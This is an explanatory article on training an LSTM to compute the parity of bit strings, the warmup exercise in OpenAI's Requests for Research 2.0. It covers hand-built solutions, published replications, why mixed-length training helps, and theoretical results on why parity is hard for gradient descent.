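# Training an LSTM to compute the parity of bit strings: the warmup problem in OpenAI's Requests for Research 2.0

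## What does the exercise ask, and how can an LSTM compute parity?

The parity of a bit string is 1 if it has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. For example, 1011 has parity 1 and 1001 has parity 0. Although a programmer can write this rule in one line, it is often surprisingly hard to train a neural network to learn it from labelled examples, so researchers have used parity to test learning methods for decades.

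In January 2018, OpenAI set parity as an exercise for newcomers to machine learning. The exercise uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a stored state from each step to the next. An LSTM's gates are learned quantities between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state stays and how much new information enters.

### The exercise

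The exercise comes from OpenAI's list Requests for Research 2.0. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, an index of posts on the forum Hacker News, dates a link to the list to 31 January 2018. The Register's 3 February news roundup, *Google code reckons it's smarter than airlines, AI funding, and lots more* (2018), described seven unsolved problems and noted that this was OpenAI's second such list.

OpenAI lists parity under the heading "Warmups", before the seven research problems, as one of two "solved starter problems". The other is a clone of the game Snake. Both warmups have one star, and the research problems have two to five. The five-star problem is a program that proves olympiad inequalities.

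The instructions are short. Train an LSTM that takes in a sequence of bits, one at a time, and outputs the parity at the end. Then compare two training sets:

- 100,000 random strings, all of length 50 (fixed-length training). What performance do you get?
- 100,000 random strings, each with its own length drawn at random from 1 to 50 (mixed-length training). Does the LSTM succeed?

OpenAI ends by asking "What explains the difference?", which assumes there is one. Fixed-length training does usually fail. This fits the finding in *The RNN Homunculus* (van Gemert, 2026) that gated networks struggle when every training example needs long memory.

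OpenAI left everything else to the reader, including the size of the LSTM, the training algorithm and its settings, the training time, and the test strings. Two people can therefore follow the instructions and get different results.

### Parity as a two-state machine

OpenAI's own name for the task is the XOR problem. XOR, or exclusive or, takes two bits and gives 1 when they differ. Parity extends this to any number of bits, because XOR-ing the bits together one after another gives the parity of the whole string. Write $x_t$ for the bit at step $t$ and $p_t$ for the parity of the first $t$ bits. Then $p_0 = 0$ and

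$$p_t = p_{t-1} \oplus x_t .$$

A finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states as it reads symbols, can compute parity. It needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It starts in the even state, switches on every 1 because a 1 flips the parity, and stays put on every 0 because a 0 leaves the parity unchanged. It does not need to store how many ones it has read or where they were.

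Grosse, in *CSC321 Lecture 15*, a set of slides on recurrent networks, works through a ten-bit example. With the parity filled in to the end, it looks like this:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Training can use either running labels (the whole bottom row, with a correct answer after every bit) or only the final label (the last entry). OpenAI asks for the final label, which gives the network one bit of feedback for fifty bits of input. The choice matters a good deal because running labels show each step of the automaton, which the network must otherwise infer. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained on the final parity alone. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) used strings of 64 values and required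 the parity at every position.

### What counts as success

Exactly half of all 50-bit strings have odd parity, so a network that always answers "odd" is right 50% of the time. A network that reads 49 of the bits perfectly and misses one does no better, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it changes the parity. Knowing only some of the bits therefore doesn't help, whereas in most classification tasks a model that notices some of the relevant features does somewhat better than chance.

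Memorising the training set would not be enough to solve the task. There are $2^{50}$ strings of length 50, about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$, and the training set holds roughly one in eleven billion of them. A large enough network could store all 100,000 with their labels, score 100% on the training set, and still score 50% on new strings. Resemblance to a stored string doesn't help either, because changing any one bit flips the parity, so the fifty nearest neighbours of a string all have the opposite label.

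Mixed-length training supplies about 2,000 strings of each length, enough to include nearly every string of up to nine bits. A lookup table that stored the training strings and guessed on all others would get about 61% on fresh strings from the same mixture, so 60% accuracy there is no evidence that a network has found the rule.

A network that has learned this solution should also compute parity correctly on strings longer than any in training, an ability called length generalization, though OpenAI did not ask for this test. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) points out that parity allows this in a straightforward way, by working from left to right and keeping the parity so far as the state. The same procedure works for strings of any length.

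The usual way to look for such a solution is gradient descent. The network starts with random weights, reads a batch of strings and outputs a probability that each string's parity is odd. A loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the labels. The training program then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no questions, a network that outputs 50% for every string has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, so a training curve that stays at 0.693 indicates that the network has learned nothing.

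Backpropagation through time computes a recurrent network's gradient. As Grosse describes it, the method unrolls the network into one copy per time step, all sharing the same weights, and differentiates through the whole chain. With 50 bits and a label only at the end, the error signal enters at step 50 and must pass back through every earlier copy to reach step 1. Grosse warns in his slides that derivatives can explode or vanish along such a chain.

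### One LSTM cell is enough

Before blaming the training, one should check that an LSTM can represent parity at all. It can, with a single memory cell.

These are the standard equations, as in the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. For one cell, with $x_t$ the current bit and $h_{t-1}$ the cell's previous output:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(w_f x_t + u_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
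i_t &= \sigma(w_i x_t + u_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(w_o x_t + u_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
g_t &= \tanh(w_g x_t + u_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{candidate}\\
c_t &= f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The cell state $c$ is the LSTM's memory. At each step, the forget gate scales down the previous cell state, the input gate scales the candidate for a new value, and the sum of the two results becomes the new cell state. The hidden state $h$ is the output passed to the rest of the network.

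To get parity out of this, the cell should hold its value on a 0 and replace it with the opposite on a 1. Take a large constant $K$, say 20, and set

$$f = \sigma(K(1-2x)), \quad i = \sigma(K(2x-1)), \quad o = 1, \quad g = \tanh(K(0.38 - h)).$$

When the bit is 0, the forget gate is almost exactly 1 and the input gate almost exactly 0, so the cell state stays the same. When the bit is 1, the gates swap values and the candidate replaces the cell state. The candidate is about +1 if the previous $h$ was below 0.38 and about −1 if it was above. The new cell state is therefore close to +1 or −1, and the new $h$ is close to $\tanh(1) = 0.76$ or to −0.76. The parity is odd whenever $h$ exceeds 0.38.

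The odd-looking threshold is there because of the start. Before the first 1 arrives, $h$ is 0, which has to count as even, and 0.38 is halfway between 0 and 0.76. Here is the string 1011:

| Bit | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | $c$ | $h$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | 0 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0.76 | odd |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 (blocked) | 1 | 0.76 | odd |
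| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.76 | even |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0.76 | odd |

The answer is odd, which is right for three ones. In terms of actual weights, the cell has twelve numbers to set, and seven of them are not zero:

| | Weight on the bit | Weight on $h$ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | −40 | 0 | 20 |
| Input gate | 40 | 0 | −20 |
| Output gate | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Candidate | 0 | −20 | 7.6 |

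The gates are never exactly 0 or 1, so the stored value decays by a few parts in a billion per step. The cell would lose a stored "odd" only after an unbroken run of more than a hundred million zeros, so the error is negligible for strings of 50 or even 5,000 bits.

Even the forget gate is unnecessary. The original LSTM of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, has none, so its cell always keeps the old value in full and adds to it. The construction above still works with $f = 1$, because each 1 in the input now alternately adds 1 to the cell state and subtracts 1 from it, and $h$ moves between 0 and 0.76.

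An LSTM needs only a few weights to compute parity, so lack of capacity does not explain a failure at this exercise. Gradient descent has to find those weights, starting from random values and using one label per string.

### Parity before 2018

Part of parity's reputation for difficulty comes from a different version of the task, in which the network gets all the bits at once. *Grid Long Short-Term Memory* (2015) calls training a generic network on this version from random initial weights a longstanding problem, and cites Marvin Minsky's work of 1972. One of the networks in that paper had 25 layers and trained on 50-bit strings, and longer strings seemed to need deeper networks. Graves also made the task hard on purpose, by presenting the bits to a recurrent network as a single vector. Without his method for letting the network take extra computing steps, its error averaged almost 40%, against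 50% for guessing.

Reading the bits one by one removes that obstacle. *Grid Long Short-Term Memory* explains that a recurrent network that remembers the previous partial result only has to learn the parity of two bits. Grosse teaches parity as a classic example of a function that is hard for a shallow feed-forward network but easy for a recurrent one, and builds the recurrent network by hand. The recurrent network's units output 1 when their input passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. One hidden unit computes the AND of the current bit and the previous output, and another computes their OR. The output unit gives 1 when OR is 1 and AND is 0, which is XOR. On the first step, the network must treat the previous output as 0.

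"Easy" in these accounts mostly means easy to build, or easy in principle. Learning from a final label on long strings was a recognised problem by the mid-1990s, and the LSTM's inventors, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, were among those working on it. In *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms* (May 1996), they tried a deliberately crude method. They filled a small recurrent network (an ordinary one, not an LSTM) with random weights between −100 and 100 and checked whether it classified 100 training strings correctly. If it did not, they drew new weights.

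On strings of 500 to 600 bits, a network with one hidden unit needed 2,906 draws on average to succeed, and a network with ten hidden units needed 2,797. A variant of the larger network without connections from hidden units to themselves needed only 250. For comparison, they quoted earlier results by Yoshua Bengio and co-workers on strings of 25 to 50 bits. In those experiments, simulated annealing, a guided form of random search, took about 810,000 trials to reach zero error, and a method that propagated discrete errors backwards still had 5% error after about 54,000 trials.

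Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio later repeated the parity figures in a joint paper, *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (1999), and added that guessing needed more draws, 41,400, when the inputs were slightly noisy. They proposed guessing as a check on benchmarks. If it solves a task quickly, then good weights are common for that network, and solving the task is little evidence that a more sophisticated algorithm works well. They did not recommend guessing as a way to train networks, since it becomes hopeless when there are many weights or the weights must be precise.

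A modern rerun, cybertronai's *rs-parity*, used 50-bit strings, the length in OpenAI's exercise. It guessed weights for a recurrent network with two hidden units, using 2,048 random strings. The main run found a solution on draw 10,253, after 15 seconds on a laptop, and that network was correct on all 4,096 new strings. Other random seeds took between 178 and 26,115 draws. The network's hidden units stayed near +1 or −1 and flipped as it read the bits, so the search had in effect found the two-state automaton. The rerun did not reproduce the 250-draw result; its networks without self-connections made no progress on strings of ten bits or more.

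Two results from the random guessing matter for gradient descent. First, the weights had to be large. cybertronai found no solution in 100,000 tries with weights drawn from between −1 and 1. Second, nearly every failed draw scored within a few points of 50%, and very few intermediate scores could show that a search was getting closer to a solution. This doesn't affect random guessing, because each draw is independent of the last, but gradient descent improves the weights in small steps and needs some slope to follow.

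## Does the LSTM learn, and why do mixed lengths help?

The published results disagree. In the most complete attempt, the LSTM did no better than guessing on 50-bit strings but learned parity from mixed lengths within a few passes over the data, which is what OpenAI's question implies should happen. Another author reported success on both datasets, and a third reported only failure. The evidence is also limited, since much of it comes from hobbyists' blog posts and code repositories, with few repeat runs. Some authors also changed the problem by giving the network labels for the parity after each bit.

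### Published attempts

The fullest attempt is *Bitsparity* (2019), a blog post by the GitHub user adityauser, who used the neural network library Keras to train an LSTM with 10 hidden units on batches of 64 strings. In the table, an epoch is one pass over the 100,000 strings, and padding means adding zeros to make all the strings the same length.

| Training strings | Epochs to pass 90% accuracy | Final accuracy |
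|---|---|---|
| Length 50 | never | 0.5 |
| Length 6 | 35 | 1 |
| Lengths 1–50, random order | 9 | 1 |
| Lengths 1–50, shortest first | 6 | 1 |
| Lengths 1–50, longest first | 27 | 1 |
| Lengths 1–50, zeros in front | 5 | 1 |
| Lengths 1–50, zeros behind | 48 | 0.97 |

For the three unpadded mixed-length runs, adityauser grouped the strings by length and trained for three epochs on each group before moving to the next. Nine epochs therefore means three rounds through all the lengths.

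adityauser doesn't state whether these accuracies refer to fresh strings. For the mixed lengths this hardly matters. A network of this size has about 500 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorise 100,000 labels, so a score near 1 means that it found the rule or something close to it. Length 6 is different, because only 64 such strings exist and a network could simply store them.

The pattern held when adityauser replaced bits with the digits 0, 1 and 2 and asked for the sum modulo 3. The LSTM reached 96% accuracy with front-padded strings but failed with fixed-length and rear-padded ones. The post reports 0.5 for the failed runs, which is probably a mistake, since guessing among three answers should give about 0.33.

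By contrast, jperl (2018), in *OpenAI XOR Warmup*, reported success on both datasets. The network converged after 16,000 strings of length 50 and after 4,000 strings of mixed length, a difference jperl attributed to shorter sequences being easier to learn. The two runs also differed in momentum (0.99 for fixed length, 0.9 for mixed), a setting that carries part of each weight change into the next. In the README, jperl gives no accuracy figures and does not state whether the network had running labels or only the final one.

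That gap matters a lot because running labels make the fixed-length task easy. In *An OpenAI Challenge* (2020), a blog post on the site tangarts, the code uses running labels and scores the network on all 50 answers. The LSTM had just two hidden units and was trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The training log shows batch accuracy of 37% at step 1,000, 87% at step 1,250 and 100% at step 1,500. At eight strings per step, the network had seen 12,000 strings by then. jperl's figure of 16,000 is close, so jperl may have used running labels too, but this is a guess.

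Running labels also remove the difference between fixed-length and mixed-length data that OpenAI asks about. A 50-bit string with a label after every bit amounts to 50 training examples, one for each prefix from 1 to 50 bits long. zmonoid (2018), in *OpenAI Request 2.0 Warmups*, made the same change within a month of OpenAI's post, summing the loss over all 50 positions, but published no results. *XOR Deep Learning Example* has code for both datasets but also gives no results.

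At the other extreme, Liby99 (2021) found in *Learning Parity with LSTM* that the network stayed at 50% accuracy, and concluded that learning parity this way is "not possible". Since a single LSTM cell can compute parity, the failure was in the training.

### Larger studies of mixed lengths

Research groups have run similar experiments more carefully. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) drew string lengths evenly from 1 to 40, generated new strings throughout training, and asked for the parity only after the end of each string. The best LSTM from ten random starts was right on 100% of strings of 41 to 500 bits, which shows that training can succeed but not how often it does.

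In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues trained ten LSTMs on 10,000 strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on strings of up to 500. When trained with the final label alone, the networks averaged 66% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Three perfect networks and seven that guessed would produce almost the same average and standard deviation.

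In another version they added a hint: on strings of odd parity, the network also had to predict at each position which symbols could come next, including "end of string". The string may end only where the parity so far is odd, so the hint includes the parity of the bits so far. Average accuracy rose to 90%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, which would result if eight runs in ten reached 100% and the other two stayed at 50%. Mixed lengths evidently don't guarantee success, at least with a tenth of OpenAI's data.

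Training on a fixed length does not always fail. Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, report that an LSTM with 16 units learned parity perfectly from random 20-bit strings. They also say that in OpenAI's exercise the LSTM failed on fixed length and succeeded on mixed lengths, but they do not name the experiment behind this.

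Mixing easy and hard examples was known to help before 2018. In one task in *Learning to Execute* (2014), an LSTM read up to 65 digits and then reproduced them. Training on mixed difficulties always beat training without a curriculum.

### A toy calculation

A very small example illustrates why 50-bit strings give gradient descent so little useful information, though it does not model the LSTM.

Let a state start at 1. Each 1 in the input multiplies the state by a single weight $w$, and each 0 leaves it alone, so after $k$ ones the state is $w^k$. The target is +1 for even parity and −1 for odd parity, which is $(-1)^k$. The solution is $w = -1$. With half the squared error as the loss, one string contributes

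$$L = \tfrac12\left(w^k - (-1)^k\right)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = k\,w^{k-1}\left(w^k - (-1)^k\right).$$

If training starts at $w = 0$, only strings with exactly one 1 contribute to the initial gradient. A string without ones has gradient 0 because its output is 1 whatever $w$ is, and a string with two or more ones has gradient 0 because of the factor $w^{k-1}$. A string with exactly one 1 has gradient 1, which pushes $w$ down towards −1. Of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$, $n$ have a single 1, so the average gradient is $n/2^n$.

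For $n = 50$ that is $4.4 \times 10^{-14}$. Among 100,000 random strings, the expected number with a single 1 is about $4 \times 10^{-9}$, and the sparsest string in the set probably has around ten ones. For lengths drawn evenly from 1 to 50, the average gradient is about 0.04, so about 4,000 of the 100,000 strings push $w$ in the right direction. Strings of ten bits or fewer contribute more than 99% of that gradient.

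Away from zero, the average gradient over all strings of length $n$ is

$$\frac{n}{2}\left[\left(\frac{1-w}{2}\right)^{n-1} + w\left(\frac{1+w^2}{2}\right)^{n-1}\right],$$

which gives these values on the way to the solution:

| $w$ | Length 50 | Lengths 1–50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.4 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.04 |
| −0.5 | $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.12 |
| −0.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

At length 50, the loss curve is almost flat until $w$ is close to the answer, and then it is steep. Long strings are therefore nearly useless for finding the rule but good for refining it. A state that shrinks by 10% at each flip loses over 90% of its size after 25 ones, so this shrinkage raises the loss much more on a long string than on a short one.

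In the toy, short strings help only because they have few ones. A second experiment by Zhou and Riis fits this. They kept every string at the same length, but set a random number of positions to 1 or −1 and left the others at 0. The label was the parity of the number of 1s. This gives roughly the same share of strings with a single 1 as mixed-length training does. At each tested length from 20 to 100, they trained ten LSTMs for up to 7.5 million steps and counted a run as a success if it passed 95% accuracy. LSTMs could still learn at length 100, but failures became more common as the strings got longer.

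The longer strings also made training more sensitive to wrong labels. In one version, some labels were wrong at the start, and the share of wrong ones fell as accuracy rose. The LSTM could handle starting with 45% wrong labels on 20-bit strings, but on 100-bit strings anything above 5% could stop it from learning.

### Why the position of the padding matters

The toy model keeps its state through any number of zeros, but an LSTM has to learn to do this. The padding runs in *Bitsparity* separate the effect of this memory problem from the effect of having too few strings with few ones. Front-padded and rear-padded data contain the same ones, so the toy gradient is 0.04 for both, but training took 5 epochs with front padding and 48 with rear padding.

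If the one-bit string 1 is padded to 50 bits with zeros in front, the network reads 49 zeros, then the 1, and answers immediately. It doesn't need to remember anything from the zeros, and the error signal reaches the 1 in a single step. If the zeros come after the 1 instead, the network has to remember the 1 for 49 more steps, so even the easiest string in the set requires long memory.

An untrained LSTM is bad at holding a bit over many steps. By default, Keras starts the forget gate at about 0.73, so the first bit's trace in the cell state shrinks to roughly $0.73^{49}$, or one five-millionth, of its original size. The error signal shrinks by the same factor on its way back along the cell state, though this estimate leaves out other routes through the hidden state. Rear padding still worked eventually, presumably because its strings with few ones let the network learn to hold a bit over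 gradually longer gaps.

When adityauser added random noise of about 0.001 to every input, front-padded training still took 5 epochs, but rear-padded training no longer worked. It may have failed because the noise in the last few inputs is thousands of times larger than what remains of an early bit.

The effect of batch order is simpler to explain. When the program trains on one length at a time, the groups of long strings produce almost no useful change until the network has learned something from the short ones, so starting with the longest wastes most of the first round. Front padding avoids this by letting strings of all lengths share a batch. A batch of 64 then contains about 13 strings of ten bits or fewer, so nearly every update includes short strings the network can learn from.

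The toy model doesn't explain the result for length 6. Its gradient at $w = 0$ for that length is $6/64$, or 0.09, more than twice the gradient for mixed lengths, yet training the LSTM took 35 epochs. Mixed-length data probably also helps by including easier versions of the task. The parity of a one-bit string is the bit itself, and the parity of a two-bit string is a single XOR. A network that can handle those has a partial solution to build on, whereas a six-bit string gives it one label for six steps.

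### From short strings to every length

Even if short strings are easy to learn, a network might memorize their answers and learn nothing about longer ones. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studies how a recurrent network goes from memorizing answers to learning a general rule.

They used a plain recurrent network with 100 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They trained it on every bit string of up to ten bits, about 2,000 in all, each labelled with its parity. Starting from small random weights, they ran gradient descent for 1,000 epochs, without momentum or regularisation (extra terms that favour simple solutions). The trained network gave the correct parity for strings as long as 10,000 bits.

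To follow what happened in between, they extracted a finite automaton from the network after each epoch. Each state is the pattern of activity in the hidden units after the network reads a training string. Two strings share a state if their patterns are nearly the same. Appending a bit to a string gives the transition to the next state.

At the start, the automaton had few states, because small weights make all the patterns similar, and its outputs were random. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string. This tree fits the training data but has no transition defined for an eleventh bit. As the training loss approached zero, the states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state. The automaton then produced an output for strings of any length, and the errors on all the longer test lengths fell at the same moment.

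Training only rewards correct answers on short strings, but this can still cause patterns to merge. Suppose two strings have nearby patterns and the same correct answer, and the network is right on only one of them. Because the output changes smoothly with the pattern, moving the pattern of the string it gets wrong closer to the other pattern improves the answer. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss by pulling the two patterns together.

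This only works if the strings also agree on everything that may follow. The strings 1 and 1011 are both odd, and they still have equal parity after any identical ending, so the network never has to tell them apart. The strings 1 and 11 always disagree. From a simplified model of two nearby patterns, van Rossem and Saxe derived an approximate condition for a merger:

$$y^*_{1,i} = y^*_{2,i}\ \text{ for every } i, \qquad C < N\,G^{\,n-m}.$$

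Here $y^*_{1,i}$ and $y^*_{2,i}$ are the correct answers for the two strings after the $i$-th shared ending, and $N$ is the number of such endings in the training data. $G$ is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network multiplies the distance between patterns, which is below 1 when the initial weights are small. $m$ is the length of the shorter string, $n$ is the length of the shortest ending, and $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the network.

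More data raises $N$ and makes mergers easier. Since $G$ is below 1 and $m$ has a minus sign, smaller initial weights and longer strings help too. For example, if $G$ were 0.5, each extra bit in $m$ would double the right-hand side. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs merged, and every one agreed on all possible endings.

The condition also implies a threshold, which van Rossem and Saxe found by varying the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. All the networks fitted their training strings, but accuracy on 100-bit strings jumped from 50% to 100% once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the networks kept the tree.

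The final automaton had more than the two states parity needs, because some equivalent states never merged. A standard procedure for removing duplicates reduced it to two states. Delétang and colleagues saw something similar in their plain recurrent network, whose patterns formed four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last bit.

OpenAI's mixed-length dataset comes close to meeting these conditions. It contains roughly 92% of all strings of up to ten bits, and so nearly all of van Rossem and Saxe's training set. In the fixed-length dataset, only about 150 of the five billion possible pairs of strings share their last 25 bits, so little pulls equivalent halfway states together.

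However, the theory covers only part of the exercise. It assumes that the network can fit its training data, which the LSTM fails to do on 50-bit strings. The supporting experiments used ReLU and tanh networks, whose units have no gates, and trained them only on short strings. The model covers two patterns at a time and leaves out noise and most effects of shared weights. Since $C$ is unknown, the theory cannot predict how much data a particular LSTM will need.

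### Measuring accuracy length by length

Anyone repeating the exercise should test each length separately, because an average over all lengths can hide where the network fails. A network that is perfect up to 30 bits and at chance beyond that scores 80%. The 97% for rear padding in *Bitsparity* could come from a network that is perfect up to 47 bits and at chance on the three longest lengths, or from one that makes occasional mistakes at every length.

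A thousand new strings at each length are enough to distinguish a network that has learned parity from one that is guessing, and testing at lengths such as 100 and 500 shows whether the rule works beyond the training lengths. Training from about ten random starts and counting the successes also helps, since an average like the 66% reported by Butoi and colleagues may not describe any single network.

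## Why is parity hard for gradient descent?

Theorists have studied parity since the 1990s as a task that gradient descent handles badly. Most of their results concern versions of the task in which the learner doesn't know which bits count, so they don't all apply to OpenAI's exercise, although people often cite them as if they did.

| Problem | The label is the parity of | Possible targets with 50 bits |
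|---|---|---|
| Random parity | an unknown subset of any size | about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Sparse parity | an unknown subset of $k$ bits | 19,600 for $k = 3$ |
| Full parity (the exercise) | every bit | 1 |

The last column matters because most proofs of hardness depend on the number of possible targets. Full parity has only one possible target, so a program that ignored the training data and XORed all the bits would always be right. Why gradient descent has trouble with full parity therefore needs a separate explanation.

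### Random parity

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, picked a random subset of the $d$ input bits and trained a network to output the parity of that subset. The network had one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units, which is enough to compute any such parity. Accuracy after a given number of steps fell as $d$ grew, and at around $d = 30$ the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

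Their explanation starts from the fact that two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, because flipping a bit that belongs to only one of the subsets changes one parity and not the other. With labels written as +1 and −1, the product of two different parities averages to zero, so they are uncorrelated.

This limits what a gradient can reveal about the target. Let $h$ be the target and let $g_j(x)$ be the rate at which the network's output on $x$ changes with weight $j$. With squared error, the only part of that weight's gradient that depends on the target is $-\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)\,g_j(x)]$, the correlation between $h$ and $g_j$. Since the $2^d$ parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with $g_j$ add up to no more than the average of $g_j^2$. A few parities may correlate well with $g_j$, but then the correlations with the rest must be tiny.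 Averaging over all targets and adding up over all weights gives the bound

$$\mathrm{Var}_h\big(\nabla F_h(w)\big) \le \frac{G(w)^2}{|\mathcal H|}, \qquad |\mathcal H| = 2^d .$$

Here $F_h$ is the average loss when the target is $h$, $\mathcal H$ is the set of possible targets, and $G(w)^2$ is an upper bound on the average squared length of the output's gradient. The variance measures how much the loss gradient differs between targets.

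For $d = 50$, the typical difference is at most $G/2^{25}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-8}\,G$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has rounding errors of about that size. Sampling noise is a much bigger problem, since a gradient computed from $B$ strings has an error of roughly $G/\sqrt{B}$. Reducing that error to $G/2^{25}$ would take about $2^{50}$ strings, which is the total number of 50-bit strings. The bound holds for every architecture, so it still applies if the network is deeper or wider.

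Kearns proved in 1998 that no algorithm can efficiently learn random parities using only statistical queries, which return estimates of averages over the data instead of individual examples. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this theorem covers gradient descent on the full data distribution, because each gradient is an average. Similar results hold for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch at each step, under limits on batch size and numerical precision.

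The training data contains enough information to identify the subset. Each labelled string is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can recover the subset from slightly more than $d$ examples, as Abbe and Sandon (2018) point out in *Provable limitations of deep learning*. For 50 bits, 60 random strings would be enough about 99.9% of the time. Gaussian elimination combines individual examples exactly, and averaging destroys the information it needs. Abbe and Sandon also argue that exact SGD can learn parities from carefully constructed starting weights, so the hardness depends on random starting weights, noise or limited memory.

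The variance bound does not explain the difficulty of this exercise, which has only one target function. With $|\mathcal H| = 1$, the right-hand side of the bound is just $G^2$, which rules out nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the difficulty in their problem comes from choosing the subset at random, and they note that a suitable LSTM can solve full parity.

Abbe and Sandon extend the argument from random targets to a fixed one. A fully connected network with independent random starting weights treats all input positions alike, so if it can't learn the parity of a random 25 of the 50 bits, it can't learn the parity of the first 25 either. But their argument also needs many possible targets, so it doesn't cover the parity of all 50 bits. There are about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ ways to choose 25 bits out of 50 and only one way to choose all 50.

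They expected full parity to fail too, by analogy with the half-size case, and ran a small experiment. The inputs were 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid with randomly blackened squares, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers memorised the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. This illustrates the problem but doesn't settle whether gradient descent fails on full parity, particularly since 1,000 images is a small sample for 169-bit inputs.

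### Sparse parity and hidden progress

Gradient descent can learn parity when only a few bits count. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on the parity of $k$ unknown bits out of $n$, using new random strings at every step to prevent memorisation. The experiments covered $n = 10$, 20 and 30 and $k = 2$, 3 and 4, with many architectures and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. In every combination, with at least one learning rate, SGD reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. The exceptions were small transformers and the narrowest networks, which needed batches of at least 16.

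The number of steps grew as $n^{O(k)}$, meaning $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$. That is close to the best possible for a method that relies on statistical queries, which needs on the order of $n^k$ queries. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives a corresponding lower bound of about $n^{k-1}$ steps for ordinary fully connected networks, which theorists have proved in special cases and conjecture more widely.

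In most of these runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. The network was making progress during the plateau, and we can see how by looking at a single ReLU unit.

Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity $y$ is the product of the $k$ relevant bits. Start with every weight equal to 1 and use the loss $-y\hat y$, where $\hat y$ is the unit's output. The unit is active when the bits add up to zero or more, so the gradient for weight $i$ is

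$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf 1[x_1+\dots+x_n \ge 0]\,\big].$$

If bit $i$ is relevant, $x_i$ already appears in $y$, so the two copies in $y\,x_i$ cancel because $x_i^2 = 1$, leaving a product of $k-1$ bits. If bit $i$ is irrelevant, $y\,x_i$ is a product of $k+1$ bits. The gradient therefore measures how strongly a majority vote correlates with the parity of those bits. The correlation differs in size between the two cases, and Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap.

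When the parity depends on only the first two of five bits, the gradient is $-3/16$ for each of the two relevant weights and $+1/16$ for each of the other three. One step of gradient descent therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest. The unit cannot compute the parity by itself, but its weights now distinguish the relevant bits from the others.

As the input length $n$ grows, the gap shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, and detecting it takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples. For ordinary two-layer networks, Barak and colleagues proved convergence only with very large batches and specially chosen starting weights. They also saw training succeed with small batches but did not prove that it would.

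To explain the plateau, Barak and colleagues analysed a simpler network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums together, each computed from its own block of bits containing one relevant bit. The gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, so if they all start equal, each follows $dw/dt = w^{k-1}$. For $k = 4$, a weight takes three quarters of the time before it blows up just to double from its starting value. Until the relevant weights are large, the irrelevant ones dominate the sums and the error barely moves. Barak and colleagues proved that with many bits per block, this network spends almost all its training time with an error of at least 49%.

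A rival explanation is that SGD wanders at random until it happens on the answer, much as random guessing did for small recurrent networks in the 1990s. Several observations count against this:

- In a million runs, none succeeded much earlier than usual. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately.
- Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when they saw different data.
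- Training time depended on $k$, although nothing in the starting weights favoured small subsets.
- At larger $n$ the power law got worse, which would not happen with an exhaustive random search over subsets.

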